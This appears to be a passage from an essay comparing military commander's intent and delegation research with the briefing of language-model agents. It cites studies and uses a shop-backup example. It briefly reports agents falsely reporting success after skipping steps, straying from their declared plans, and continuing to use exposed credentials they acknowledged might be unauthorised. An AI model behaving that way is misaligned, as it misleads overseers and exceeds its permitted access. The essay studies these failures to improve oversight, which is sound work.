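Shattuck doubted six of the 17 matches. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and arrived at the right answer by accident. In the other three, the company commander's answer differed substantially from the battalion commander's, but the battalion commander had accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, 11 of the 32 responses matched.

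All of the wrong answers came from officers who had already given a backbrief, and Shattuck's account of their mistakes helps explain why the backbrief was not enough. The officers whose answers matched first worked out where their own and the enemy's forces were. They referred to the battalion order and its intent statement, and realised they had to coordinate with their neighbours before acting. Those who failed generally didn't refer to the intent statement. One moved his company when there was no time, and the enemy would have hit it in the flank on the way. A few refused to act until they knew more. Others didn't use information they had about the enemy, or stuck to their assigned mission when a nearby event was endangering its purpose. Sometimes the two commanders disagreed about what a term such as "delay" meant.

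A backbrief is unlikely to reveal most of these faults, because an officer can describe the plan well and still freeze when it fails. The two officers can even miss a disagreement over what "delay" means, since both use the word and each assumes the meaning he learned. To find it, the commander would have to ask what the captain will physically do to delay the enemy, and for how long.

The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for anywhere from one week to 21 months, and those who had served longer didn't appear to match more often. Sixteen officers are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the finding makes sense because an officer needs the intent statement only when events depart from the plan. A captain can serve under someone for a year and a half and rarely have to interpret it under pressure. According to Shattuck, Army schools had students write intent statements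 but gave them almost no practice in acting on someone else's.

His remedy was to turn the experiment into training. The battalion's second-in-command writes three to five situation reports in which the plan has failed, or has succeeded early, but the intent still holds. The commander reasons aloud on film about what each subordinate should do, and then the subordinates do the same. They watch the recordings together to find where their reasoning diverged. The exercise supplements the backbrief, which doesn't cover what subordinates will do when the plan no longer applies.

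The pocket card for "what if" discussions, which Orvis and colleagues later designed for company commanders, works on the same principle. In their interviews, they noticed that many commanders asked one "what if" after another without discussing why an answer did or didn't fit their intent, so the card tells the leader to ask for the thinking behind each answer. After trying it, 70 per cent of the participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. Shared understanding also rose, but the discussions may not have caused the rise, because the researchers compared the same teams before and after the session, with no control group, and had put some of the teams together for the day. They also measured understanding with a questionnaire, so it is unclear whether the discussions would improve decisions when a mission changes.

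### A matching answer and an acceptable one

Stewart calls Shattuck's experiment groundbreaking but objects to what it measured. The battalion commanders judged whether a response matched the course of action they had proposed, not whether it fell within their intent, which is a looser requirement and the one that mission command is supposed to impose. If the captain blocks the road from the near bank when the battalion commander would have looked for a ford, their answers don't match, but the captain has still met the intent of keeping the enemy from the town.

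Stewart explains the difference with a diagram of all the possible solutions to a military problem. Some are illegal, unethical or unprofessional. The commander would accept some of the rest, and has a favourite among those. Shattuck's test measured how close subordinates came to the favourite. An army that practised "problem bounding" might have marked the same answers as correct.

The three responses "along the right lines" support his case. The battalion commanders may have accepted them because they were within the intent, in which case Shattuck was wrong to take them out. Nobody asked whether any of the 15 other mismatches were also acceptable. The result therefore depends heavily on the counting rule:

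| Counting rule | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The battalion commander called it a match | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| As above, without the three accidental matches | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Also without the three that differed in substance | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Within the intent, if 5 of the 15 mismatches were acceptable | 19 of 32 | 59% |
| Within the intent, if all 15 were acceptable | 29 of 32 | 91% |

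The last two rows are hypothetical. They start from the 14 responses that weren't accidents and add mismatches that a battalion commander might have accepted if asked. The true figure could easily be over half, but it is very unlikely to be 91 per cent. No commander would accept some of the errors, such as a move that exposes the company's flank, or a company that carries on with its task while the battalion loses the battle. The figure of about a third that Rolls used in his argument against intent paragraphs is the strictest of the five. With so few officers, chance alone could move any of these percentages by 15 points or more.

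Shattuck favoured the stricter rule because he wanted subordinates to respond as the commander would if he could see the situation through their eyes, which would let him predict and coordinate their actions. Stewart grants this advantage but warns that the rule may suppress subordinates' creativity. Which rule is right depends on who else relies on the decision. If a neighbouring company is about to fire on the near bank, the captain's otherwise good idea of blocking the road from there could be fatal.

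Whitworth and Hone, of the UK Defence Academy, proposed a less rigid measure in *Assessing the transmission of Commander's Intent* (2007). Commanders read orders written by officers two and three levels below them and mark on a line, from "minimally" to "totally", how well those orders conveyed their intent. Software converts the mark into a score out of 100. This avoids classifying every case as a match or mismatch, but Whitworth and Hone had not yet tried it in a real command setting when they presented it. It also rates written orders, so it has the same weakness as a backbrief. A better repeat of Shattuck's experiment would ask the battalion commander two separate questions: is this what you would have done, and would you have accepted it?

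### Plans that agents submit for approval

Both checks are easy to use with an agent, and each takes seconds. A user can ask it to restate the task, which is a confirmation brief, or to write a plan and wait for approval, which is a backbrief.

The short version of the backup brief told the agent to "free up 200 GB", but the disk already had 40 GB free and the backup needed 200 GB in total. If the agent first restates the task as "I'll clear another 160 GB", the owner can see how it read the request and correct any misunderstanding before it deletes anything. Designers can also have an agent ask what is meant when a request has several possible meanings, but this only helps if the agent notices the ambiguity.

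A larger weakness of plan approval is the user. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. People who took part could repair flawed plans and correct mistakes during execution, which could improve results. But taking part didn't help them judge when to trust the outcome. The researchers suspect that people trusted the agent when it was wrong because its plans sounded plausible. Taking part also tired people and made them less confident in their decisions, and on some tasks they made the plan worse.

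A battalion commander hearing a backbrief has usually done the captain's job, but the person approving an agent's plan may have delegated the work because they don't know how to do it. Explanations can partly make up for this. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small user study comparing language models with conventional planning software. People judged more accurately whether a plan was correct when the model explained it, but the explanation had little effect on how much they trusted the model. Letting the model refine its plan showed some sign of raising trust but didn't make their judgements significantly more accurate. If that holds more widely, a user who asks for two rounds of changes may become more confident in the plan without judging it any more accurately.

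Even a good plan is useful as a check only if the agent follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues tested whether agents do. They had three models, none of them among the strongest available, write plans and then carry out tasks in four test environments: two with websites, one with software bugs and one with household chores in a simulated home. The agent could read its plan while it worked, but nothing forced it to keep to the plan. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out all the planned steps in order, with extra steps allowed in between.

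The agents followed 12 per cent of their plans in the weakest combination of model and environment and 68 per cent in the best. They followed longer plans much less often. On one of the website tests, a DeepSeek model followed 73 per cent of its plans with fewer than four steps, 39 per cent of those with four or five, and 6 per cent of those with more than ten. The longest plans were rare in some of the tests, so the exact figures for them are uncertain, but the decline appears for all three models.

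A low figure isn't necessarily bad, because under mission command leaving the plan is sometimes right. An agent that skips step four after discovering it is pointless would count as a failure here. But when the researchers built software that held the agent to the type of plan it had chosen, the share of household tasks completed rose from 48 to 92 per cent, and the share of software bugs fixed rose from 36 to 44 per cent. Some of the household gain may come from a method that carries out several plans and keeps the most promising result. Still, if the agents had mostly been leaving their plans for good reasons, holding them to a type of plan should have lowered these shares.

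A simpler remedy is to remind the agent of the plan as it works. In *From Plan to Action* (2026), Hirzel and Jabbarvand analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent, using four models and eight variations of the plan in its instructions. A standard plan helped the agent fix more bugs, and repeating the plan periodically reduced violations of it. The agent did worse with a poor plan than with none. If a user carelessly approves a poor plan, an agent that follows it will therefore do worse than if nobody had asked for a plan.

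### What agents do when they are stuck

Shattuck's first report has a close counterpart in tests of agents. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), by Chen, Hayashi and colleagues at Salesforce, uses tasks that an agent performs by typing computer commands. The researchers altered feasible tasks to make them impossible. In some, they removed something the task needed; in others, they made the requirements contradictory or too vague to satisfy. A third group contained traps that the agent could discover only after starting work. One task is to recover eleven records when only five ever existed.

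The agent used GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, and had instructions for abandoning a task. To pass, it had to identify the obstacle, avoid inventing a result, abandon the task in the prescribed way and give the correct reason. It identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked tasks (84 per cent) but passed only 26 (41 per cent). In the other 28 tasks where it identified the obstacle, it failed at least one of the remaining requirements.

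Stewart's objection applies here too, because the test accepts only one kind of response. An agent would presumably fail if it recovered the five real records and clearly told the user that the other six had never existed, although many users would be happy with that. So the 28 failures probably include some acceptable answers, and the published results don't show how many. Others are surely real failures. The researchers cite an incident from 2026 in which an agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, and the activity continued anyway.

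They also tried to close the gap without retraining the model, by using an automated search to rewrite the instructions and control software around it. When the search rewarded only correct abandonment, the pass rate rose from 45 to 94 per cent on the tasks used for the search. On a separate set of customer-service tasks, however, the tuned agent still passed only eight of 32 blocked tasks, and the number of feasible tasks it completed fell from 19 of 32 to nine. When the search rewarded completion as well as correct abandonment, the agent still completed 19 feasible tasks but passed only ten blocked ones, an improvement too small to mean much. Teaching an agent when to give up seems harder than teaching it to give up more often.

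In another of their experiments, they had the control software write the notice of abandonment whenever it detected an obstacle. A correct notice appeared in 53 of 64 tasks, though the agent had written none of them. Someone reading only the notices would have mistakenly credited the agent with excellent judgement.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested the same kind of situation by running each task with several agents, finding the tools that every successful run had used, and removing them. It then tested nine models and found weaknesses in how well they noticed that the task had become impossible. The method assumes that any tool used in every successful run is essential, which may not always be true. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) documents agents that, instead of stopping, invent buttons that aren't on the screen, fill in the wrong fields, skip the impossible step, or report success.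 In all of these scenarios, the agent could have reported the problem or messaged the user.

Tests based on Shattuck's other report, in which the work goes better than expected, are much harder to find. Agent benchmarks usually end when the task is done, so they don't show whether an agent that finishes early would stop, carry on needlessly or look for something else to do. This omission is serious for agents allowed to delete files, spend money or send messages.

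### Why a fluent restatement proves little

These results give several reasons not to rely on an agent's account of its task. A language model can write a good paraphrase from the words of the brief alone. If the owner wrote that payment records matter more than the backup, the agent can repeat that back. Applying that priority at 1 a.m. to a file with a misleading name is a different problem, which the agent hasn't yet faced when it paraphrases the brief.

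The same is true of a captain who repeats an order, but the commander has other evidence about the captain, who has passed courses, led exercises and probably made a few mistakes the commander saw. People also tend to hesitate when they are unsure, so a halting confirmation brief can be a warning. A model may write equally smoothly whether or not it will act well, so its brief may give no such warning. The smooth prose may also, as He and colleagues suspect, make people trust the agent more than they should.

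A restatement is still useful. If it is wrong, the user learns with almost no effort that the agent has misunderstood, and has good reason to stop it. The restatement also becomes part of the text that the agent reads while it works, so a clear statement of purpose may help to keep it on course, as the reminders did for coding agents. But a correct restatement is only a weak reason to leave the agent unattended.

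### Two situation reports for the backup

The shop owner can check the agent's understanding better with a question modeled on Shattuck's two reports. After the agent has perfectly restated the full seven-part brief, the owner might ask, "The old logs free only 40 GB. What do you do?"

With the 40 GB already free, that makes 80 GB, and the backup needs 200 GB. A good answer is that the agent would compress newer logs, check that none of the files hold payment records, and message the owner at 1 a.m. if it was still short of space. A worrying answer is that it would look for other large files to delete, or leave the product photographs out of the backup.

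An agent that has only the short version of the brief could give several reasonable answers, such as compressing newer logs, which loses nothing, or waking the owner. The owner should judge each answer by Stewart's standard, which is whether it is acceptable, even if the owner would have done something else.

The other question is what the agent should do once the first folder has freed 200 GB. The disk then has 240 GB free, which is more than enough, so the agent should stop deleting and check that customers can still place orders. Under the owner's original one-line order, it would have carried on through every other folder. A more ambitious agent might suggest also clearing space for tomorrow's backup, but the brief covers only tonight, so the agent can put the idea in its morning report.

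Both answers show only what the agent says, and here too it might recognise an obstacle but fail to act on it. A stronger check is to copy the server, arrange the files so that one of these situations occurs, and let the agent work on the copy. Repeating the test matters because the same model may act differently each time it is given the same brief. A technician can run it twenty times in an afternoon, with the agent remembering none of the earlier attempts, whereas a commander can't test a captain at the same bridge that way. The test is worth the trouble for a company that gives an agent the same brief every night, but for a single night's backup the owner would do better to stay up until the deletions are finished.

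## How human-autonomy teaming research turned intent into instructions for machines

Engineers were trying to give machines a commander's intent long before language models could read one. Most of the early work concerned unmanned military vehicles and was part of human-autonomy teaming, the study of people working with machines that make some decisions themselves. One operator can't steer eight drones by hand, and may lose contact with any of them. Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, who study teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, point out that jamming is an integral part of warfare, so nobody can count on a permanent data link. Much like a captain whose radio has failed, a drone that has lost its link has to act on whatever its operator told it beforehand.

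Armies can leave part of an order unstated because soldiers' training fills it in. Human-autonomy teaming researchers couldn't rely on that training, so they had to work out exactly what an order contains and how to put it in a form a machine could use.

### Five ways to delegate

In *Delegation Architectures*, Christopher Miller of the Minnesota firm Smart Information Flow Technologies treats the problem as an old one, since people have directed other people who think for themselves for thousands of years. Miller calls it delegation when a supervisor hands over a task, keeps responsibility for the result and lets the subordinate decide some of the details. This works only if the supervisor knows what the subordinate can do and the two share a language for talking about tasks, goals and limits.

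Miller lists five kinds of instruction that such a language should be able to express. Each puts its own duty on the subordinate. The shop owner's full order about the backup contains all five:

| What the supervisor gives | Example from the backup order | The subordinate's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: a state of the world to bring about | Have 200 GB free by 2 a.m. | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it's impossible |
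| Plan: a series of actions | Delete the old logs, oldest first | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report being unable to |
| Negative constraint: an action or state to avoid | Don't restart the shop's programs | Avoid it if possible, and report if not |
| Stipulation: an action or state that must be part of the work | Check the free space as you go | Do it if possible, and report if not |
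| Policy: how much various outcomes are worth | Payment records come before the shop's uptime, and uptime before the backup | Get as much value as possible |

The duties help explain why the owner's original one-line order, "Delete all logs older than 30 days," was so risky. It is a plan, so an agent that follows it has done its duty even if the backup then fails. A bare goal has the opposite fault, because it allows "any available means," including deleting the payment records. Miller expected supervisors to combine the methods so that each covered gaps in the others.

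Policy is the only method that doesn't require the agent to report failure. A goal can turn out to be impossible, but at least one option always has the highest score, even when all the options are bad. An agent with only a policy therefore always has something to do, and its instructions never require it to stop and call the owner.

Unlike Klein's seven components, the list leaves out the purpose behind the goal and the rationale for the plan. In the systems he describes, the designers thought about purposes when they wrote the tasks, but the machine received only the tasks.

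### Calling a play

Miller's best-known system, Playbook, takes its name from team sports. A coach who calls a play conveys a goal and a rough plan in a word or two, and the players fill in the rest. The play also limits the methods they can use. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, gives the example of American football's Hail Mary pass, where several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws to one of them. The players can do this in endless ways, but running with the ball isn't a Hail Mary, even if it gains just as much ground.

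Miller and colleagues at Honeywell Laboratories built a prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft. It offered three plays: interdiction, suppression of enemy air defences, and airfield denial, which means stopping the enemy from using an airfield. An operator who chose airfield denial would go through these steps:

1. The system looks up the play in its shared task model, a library of tasks broken down into smaller tasks. The model holds what any trained pilot would know, which is that the aircraft must fly in, attack and fly out, and that they may also have to attack the air defences.
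2. The operator marks four places on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. These are stipulations, and the system can't plan without them.
3. The operator decides how much more to specify. It is possible to press "Finish Plan" at once, or to open up the flight in, choose between flying in formation and dispersing, set an altitude limit and pick the aircraft. The menus list only the options that are currently feasible.
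4. The planning software fills in everything the operator left open, down to actions that the aircraft's control software can carry out.
5. If no plan satisfies all the conditions, the planner reports this. The target might be farther away than the fuel allows, for example.

An operator could make as few as five selections, presumably the play and the four places, and get a workable plan for several aircraft. One who cared about the details could spend much longer. Miller wanted a later version to keep checking the plan during the flight and alert the operator when a headwind or a breakdown had made the mission impossible.

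The shared task model avoids the kind of misunderstanding that Shattuck's officers had over the word "delay". In Playbook, the model specifies what "airfield denial" means, and the operator can open it and look. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, which Miller wrote with the psychologist Raja Parasuraman in 2007, requires a shared model of this kind for any delegation to machines.

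The drawback is that somebody has to write the model, and the machine has no information beyond it. The prototype had no way for the operator to add a new type of mission. Even a familiar mission could cause trouble if it started from an unusual position. When an operator assigns airfield denial to a drone that is already circling, the drone should skip takeoff and the operator should expect it to. Miller listed this among the problems his group was still working on, though a human pilot would not need to be told.

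### Policies as sums

Sometimes a supervisor has to give instructions well in advance, for circumstances that nobody can predict. Miller's answer is a policy, which in its simplest form is a set of rules with a value attached to each. If rule *i* has the value *vᵢ*, then the value of a situation *s* is

V(s) = Σ vᵢ rᵢ(s),

where rᵢ(s) is 1 if the situation satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The machine predicts the situation that each of its options would lead to, adds up the values and takes the option with the highest total.

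Suppose a robot truck has to bring ammunition to the captain at the bridge. The brigade has given it four rules, and there are three ways to get there.

| Rule | Value | Main road | Forest track | River track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives before 0600 | +5 | yes | no | yes |
| Stays out of the enemy's sight | +4 | no | yes | no |
| Gets in the ambulances' way | −8 | yes | no | no |
| Keeps half its fuel | +1 | yes | yes | yes |
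| Total | | −2 | 5 | 6 |

The truck takes the river track. If the enemy moves closer and the commander raises the value of staying hidden from 4 to 7, the forest track scores 8 and the truck goes that way. The commander doesn't have to name a route in either case. Winner and colleagues found the same advantage when people worked from stated priorities.

But if the truck only adds up values, enough small benefits can outweigh a prohibition. Suppose the staff add a rule worth 9 points for delivering a heavy spare engine, and only the main road can bear the weight. The main road now scores 7 against the river track's 6, so the truck takes it and gets in the ambulances' way. If the commander means that nothing may delay the ambulances, the rule has to be a negative constraint, which the truck checks before it adds up any values.

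Miller's group used a simpler rule in a system for allocating bandwidth on a battlefield network. A commander gives each kind of request an importance between 0 and 1, based on who wants the information, what it is about, where it comes from and where it is going. Requests for weather information might get 0.2, while a request for weather data from a particular satellite to support a reconnaissance task gets 0.8. The second request matches both entries. The system uses the first match in the list rather than adding the values, so specific entries normally come first. If the general entry came first, the reconnaissance request would get only 0.2.

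The system can also combine the policies of several levels of command. In Miller's example, a unit's commander rates a request at 0.9. The next commander up rates it at 0.5 and has told the system to use the higher commander's figure, so 0.5 replaces 0.9. The commander above that rates it at 0.7 and has asked for an average, so the final rating is 0.6. Written orders handle the same problem by quoting the intent of higher headquarters, and the subordinate has to work out how it fits with the immediate commander's intent.

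Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, tried to have software infer an operator's priorities instead of having the operator state them as numbers. His model represents how the operator wants the work done as a ranking of goals and a list of constraints. He collected rankings from people operating simulated remotely piloted aircraft as events in the simulation changed, then had an algorithm predict the rankings from the situation. Its accuracy was acceptable by his own rule of thumb. Schneider criticises earlier systems of this type because operators couldn't see the intent the software had inferred, and so found it hard to correct. This is a good argument for showing the operator the predicted ranking before the software acts on it.

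### Whether delegation helps the operator

When Miller described these systems, nobody had rigorously tested whether people performed better with them. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005), a paper Miller co-authored, reported three experiments that provided the first real evidence. Participants played capture the flag in a simulation called RoboFlag, supervising up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. They could call plays, steer robots from point to point by hand, or both.

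In one experiment, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions against an opponent that was unpredictably aggressive or defensive. In another, people did best when they could switch freely between plays and manual control, although this slightly increased their workload. The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract an order could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight.

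This result is awkward because supervising many robots at once is the main reason to delegate. Perhaps choosing how to give an order takes time, and an operator with eight robots has none to spare. If so, a person running many agents may be better off with a few well-tested standard orders than with complete freedom over how to brief each one. Perceptronics Solutions (2007), a firm considering similar interfaces, regarded the RoboFlag experiments as only a partial validation because the task was relatively simple.

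Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa tried the idea in a more realistic setting. Twenty pilots evaluated a Playbook interface for single-pilot flights, in which the pilot shares tasks and authority with an autonomous teammate. The pilots preferred it for working with the teammate, but in interviews they stressed that they also needed something closer to human communication, which a menu of plays doesn't offer. Pilots' preferences don't always match what makes them safer, so this is weaker evidence than a success rate.

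Playbook's developers later turned to situations that their plays didn't fit. In work for the US Army, they classified the ways this can happen and ran three experiments on some of them. Plays had already proved useful in the situations they were meant for. The concern was that people who depend on plays might become complacent, lose practice at doing the work by hand, or keep trusting a play that no longer suits the circumstances. Suppose the enemy has moved its aircraft from the airfield to a stretch of motorway. The operator can still call airfield denial, and the drones will execute the play correctly but attack an empty runway. A play that almost fits is probably more dangerous than no play, because an operator without one at least knows the situation is unusual.

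*How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams* (2023), a Radboud University thesis, compares delegating plays with two extremes, delegating single tasks and delegating whole goals. In a kitchen, a task might be to chop an onion, a play to make soup, and a goal to keep the customers fed. Participants used all three forms while cooking in a simulated two-dimensional kitchen with an AI teammate, whose abilities the experiment impaired to different degrees. The thesis compared performance, trust, how much control participants felt they had, and whom they held responsible. Each form had strengths and weaknesses, so the thesis recommends matching the form to the situation and to the ways the system might fail.

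Designers of military systems still use these categories. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) places task, play, goal and mission delegation on an eight-level scale of automation for uncrewed naval boats. The researchers built one interface for delegating tasks and another for delegating goals, and had two naval experts use both in a scenario with increasing time pressure. The experts did not consistently prefer either one. The researchers then combined the two, and two other experts preferred different levels of automation for different parts of a decision. In the combined version, the software collects and interprets information largely by itself, the operator chooses from a ranked list of actions, and safety-critical actions require the operator's approval.

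With only four experts, the finding is tentative. In the approval step, a safety-critical action can go ahead once a visible countdown runs out, so an operator who is busy elsewhere approves it by doing nothing. Under mission command, a captain who can't reach the commander may also act, but after considering whether to wait, which nobody has to do when the countdown runs out.

### Seven levels of intent for a robot

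Soldiers don't use menus or plays to give one another orders, and the US Army Research Laboratory wanted robots that could take spoken ones. It needed to know what understanding a soldier's intent would involve. Holder (2017) addressed this question in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* by describing seven types of behaviour, based on earlier research and conversations with people in the field. The types run roughly from simple to complex, depending on how much the robot has to interpret and how much it has to know before it receives the order. Each type builds on the knowledge that the earlier ones require.

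| Type | Example | What the robot must already know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | "Carry this object from point A to point B" | A set of commands, a route and a map |
| 2. Ambiguous reference | "Go behind the parked car" | What a car looks like, which car the speaker means, and whose viewpoint decides what is "behind" it |
| 3. Performance condition | "Go there undetected" | How terrain, buildings and lines of sight affect who can see it |
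| 4. Working out the task | "Search the buildings in this area for threats" | What counts as a threat here, where threats hide, and how sure to be before moving on |
| 5. Adapting to change | Breaking off a search to recover a casualty | Which tasks outrank others, the phases of the mission and the signs of each, and the planned end state |
| 6. Several people | Taking requests from a whole squad | Each person's role, which messages count as orders, and whose order comes first |
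| 7. No regular human input | Choosing its own tasks to support a mission | A flexible order like a commander's intent, a way to weigh risk against reward, and when to protect itself |

Holder considers only types 4 and above a real test of intent. A robot told to sneak behind a car chooses only its path. A robot told to look for threats has to decide what to look at, and two robots with the same sensors might reasonably search different windows.

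The jump from type 4 to type 5 is also large. To adapt, a robot first has to recognise that the situation has changed enough to matter. Even a clear report of the change may not be enough, since Shattuck's company commanders received such reports and many of their responses still weren't what their battalion commanders expected. Holder's robot would need the planned end state for comparison and a list of the tasks that always take priority, even if the order doesn't mention them.

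The shop's agent is at the fourth level when its owner asks it to make room for the backup and leaves it to find the files. It is at the fifth if it stops when it finds that the technician has already moved the backup to another disk. If the technician can also send it instructions, it is at the sixth and needs to know whether the technician may overrule the owner.

Holder allows the robot to ask for clarification at any level, but it still has to notice that it needs to ask. He also assumes that the robots have no authority to use lethal force. Giving them that authority would require them to weigh harm to civilians, the choice between killing and capturing, and the effect on local opinion, which he describes as a much larger problem. He offered the seven types as a starting point for developers and hadn't tested any robot against them. He acknowledges that the order isn't strict. Taking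 very simple commands from several people at once might be harder for a robot than searching a building for one person.

### Formal languages for orders

Until recently, the usual way to make an order clear to a machine was to restrict what the person could say. The Army Research Laboratory and British scientists developed Controlled English, a specialised form of English that software can reason with. Holder recounts that researchers prepared one version for intelligence work by pairing the software with a human analyst and taking the version's vocabulary and rules of inference from their exercises together.

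Other researchers translate orders into logic. Linear temporal logic, for instance, adds operators such as G, "at all times", and F, "at some time", to ordinary logical statements. Part of the captain's order could then read

F(*road blocked*) ∧ G(¬*road mined*),

which means that the company must block the road at some point and must never mine it. Software can check a plan against this formula and find every step that would break it. But somebody has to write the formula, and a commander who is drafting orders at midnight is unlikely to volunteer. The formula also contains no purpose, so it can't tell anyone whether a road that an abandoned truck happens to be blocking is good enough.

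### Learning to extract goals and constraints

Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023), a team led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to automate the translation. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* treats commander's intent as a set of goals and constraints, and describes a model trained to find them in a paragraph of ordinary English. The team's examples came from the board game Risk, where players compete for territory with armies.

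The researchers recruited 230 people online. Each participant saw a map of 21 territories with two opponents' troops already in place, and added 14 troops of their own. Participants then rated six goals from −100 to 100. For the goal of maximising battles, the scale ran from fighting as little as possible to fighting as often as possible. They also chose up to eight constraints, such as keeping troops on a particular continent. Finally, they described their strategy in their own words, writing 99 words on average. The researchers collected 1,053 examples this way.

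Their model was a version of RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. It had to place each goal in one of five bands and select constraints from 190 possibilities. Because people had listed their constraints in no particular order, the training compared the model's list with theirs using the best-matching pairing. The researchers also trained the model on 4,000 strategies that a computer had generated from templates.

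For the test, they set aside 30 strategies and had 114 other people interpret three each, after a tutorial and a worked example. They gave the same information to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. On average, the trained model placed 2.76 of the six goals in the right band, compared with 1.87 for the people and 2.10 for ChatGPT. Of the eight constraints, the model got 5.53 right, the people 4.28 and ChatGPT 3.80. Across repeated splits of the data, the model's accuracy was about 46 per cent for goals and 68 per cent for constraints.

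The model inferred commanders' intent better than people did, but goal scores were low for everyone. With five bands, random guessing would score 1.2 out of six, and the people scored only 0.67 more than that. Tambwekar and colleagues suggest that people use the scale differently, which seems a likelier explanation than that they understood so little of what they read. One writer who plans to "avoid fights where possible" may mean −50 and another −100, and a reader can't tell which from the paragraph. The model had about a thousand examples of how these writers used the scale, while the people and ChatGPT had one.

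The constraint scores also need caution. Few people would use all eight slots, and in the researchers' illustration an empty slot counts as correct when the writer also left one empty, so a reader can score points for constraints that don't exist. The writers described their strategies just after filling in the form, so they may have borrowed its wording. That would have made their constraints easier to find than those in an order from someone who had never seen the form. The study also doesn't show whether 5.53 out of eight is good enough to act on, because nobody had an agent play the game using the extracted goals. Even one missing constraint can matter in an order to a company if it is, for example, the ban on mining the road.

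### What language models have changed

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence of how current models would do on the same test. A newer model would presumably find more of the constraints, but it would not necessarily do much better on the goals, because no reader can recover a number that the writer never stated. Asking the writer would fix this, as would having the writer rank the priorities, because a ranking means the same thing to everybody.

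Most of the old limits on language are gone. A language model can take an order in whatever words the user chooses, so nobody has to learn Controlled English or pick from three missions on a menu. It also has much of the general knowledge that Holder's fourth level requires, such as what a backup is or that people hide in buildings. Users can also write new plays, which Miller's prototype didn't allow. Google Cloud's *ハンドブックを使用してエージェントを構築する* (roughly, "Building agents with playbooks") has the user give a playbook a name, a goal, a set of steps and some sample conversations. Its example is a shirt shop assistant whose goal is to help customers buy shirts. The shared name may be a coincidence, but Miller also combined a goal with a partial plan.

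In exchange, designers have given up some of the old planners' strengths. Playbook's planner searched for a plan and, if it found none, could report that the order was impossible. A language-model agent doesn't do this search unless someone builds it in. In the Salesforce tests of 2026, the agent often identified an obstacle and then mishandled it. Playbook's plans also contained only steps that its designers had defined, and the aircraft's software carried them out. The agents that Oota and colleagues tested in 2026 often strayed from their own plans.

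Miller's later work on trust depends on an assumption that has also become dated. He wrote in 2014 that delegating to machines avoids one of the main sources of mistrust between people, because machines, "to date at least", never try to mislead a supervisor about following instructions. The agents in MIRAGE-Bench sometimes reported success after skipping a step they couldn't perform. A shop owner who reads such a report in the morning has to check the disk, whether or not anything like intention lay behind it.

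Miller wrote about a person supervising machines. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a more recent framework, allows either party to be a person or an AI, as when an orchestrator hands work to a subagent. It defines delegation as including a transfer of authority and responsibility, clear boundaries, clarity of intent and some way to establish trust. Much of this was already in Miller's requirements. A language model makes these elements easier to express, but somebody still has to decide who holds the authority, and the orchestrator may pass on less than it received.

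One way to recover the lost reliability, which Tambwekar and colleagues had in mind, is to have a language model translate the user's words into goals and constraints. Conventional software then looks for a plan that satisfies them or reports that none exists. Oota and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, since their agents completed far more household tasks when software held them to the type of plan they had chosen.

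The weak point is then the translation. Suppose the shop owner writes, "Don't lose any payment records", and the model turns this into a rule against deleting anything in the folder named "payments". The planner can prove that its plan obeys the rule, but the plan will still delete transaction records if the payment program keeps them among the old logs.

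## How designers of language-model agents use the model

AI companies publish plenty of advice on what to put in the orders that users can now give agents in ordinary language. Under much of this advice, as in mission command, the user states the result, sets the limits and leaves the method to the agent. The companies seem to have arrived at it by watching their own models succeed and fail, not by borrowing from the army, though some people who write about agents do cite military doctrine.

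### Who cites doctrine

Wolfe, in *Outcome-Based Instructions*, tells fellow software developers to brief capable models the way a US commander briefs subordinates. His example of an intent is to deny the enemy access to a bridge. The plan puts one company on each flank, one on the main approach and one in overwatch. If the plan fails, the company commanders still know their objective. But an intent statement should also give the purpose. Without it, a commander who finds the bridge already destroyed can't tell whether to go home or guard the nearest ford. Wolfe likewise recommends giving agents a goal they can check, but doesn't mention giving them a reason.

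A former British Army intelligence officer who blogs as rob137 borrows more from military training. Officers at Sandhurst learn to leave at least a third of the available time for their subordinates' planning, and to plan thoroughly but be ready to change the plan. With agents, rob137 suggests letting the model propose an approach, because users will build their blind spots into any design they dictate. rob137 bases this advice on experience and is suitably cautious, writing that prescribing the structure of the code "probably won't get better results".

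Marshall (2026), a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, argues in *The Digital Battle Staff* that armies solved the problem of coordinating many agents two centuries ago and that AI companies are now repeating the work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have built systems in which one agent divides a task and others carry out the parts, much as Napoleon's staff did. Marshall asserts, but does not show, that none of these teams consulted military doctrine, and compares the likeness to that between the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately.

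The companies' documents fit that account. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* and *Using GPT-6* do not mention military doctrine. The companies compare the model to a coworker instead. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes the model as "a brilliant but new employee", and OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, describes it as a teammate.

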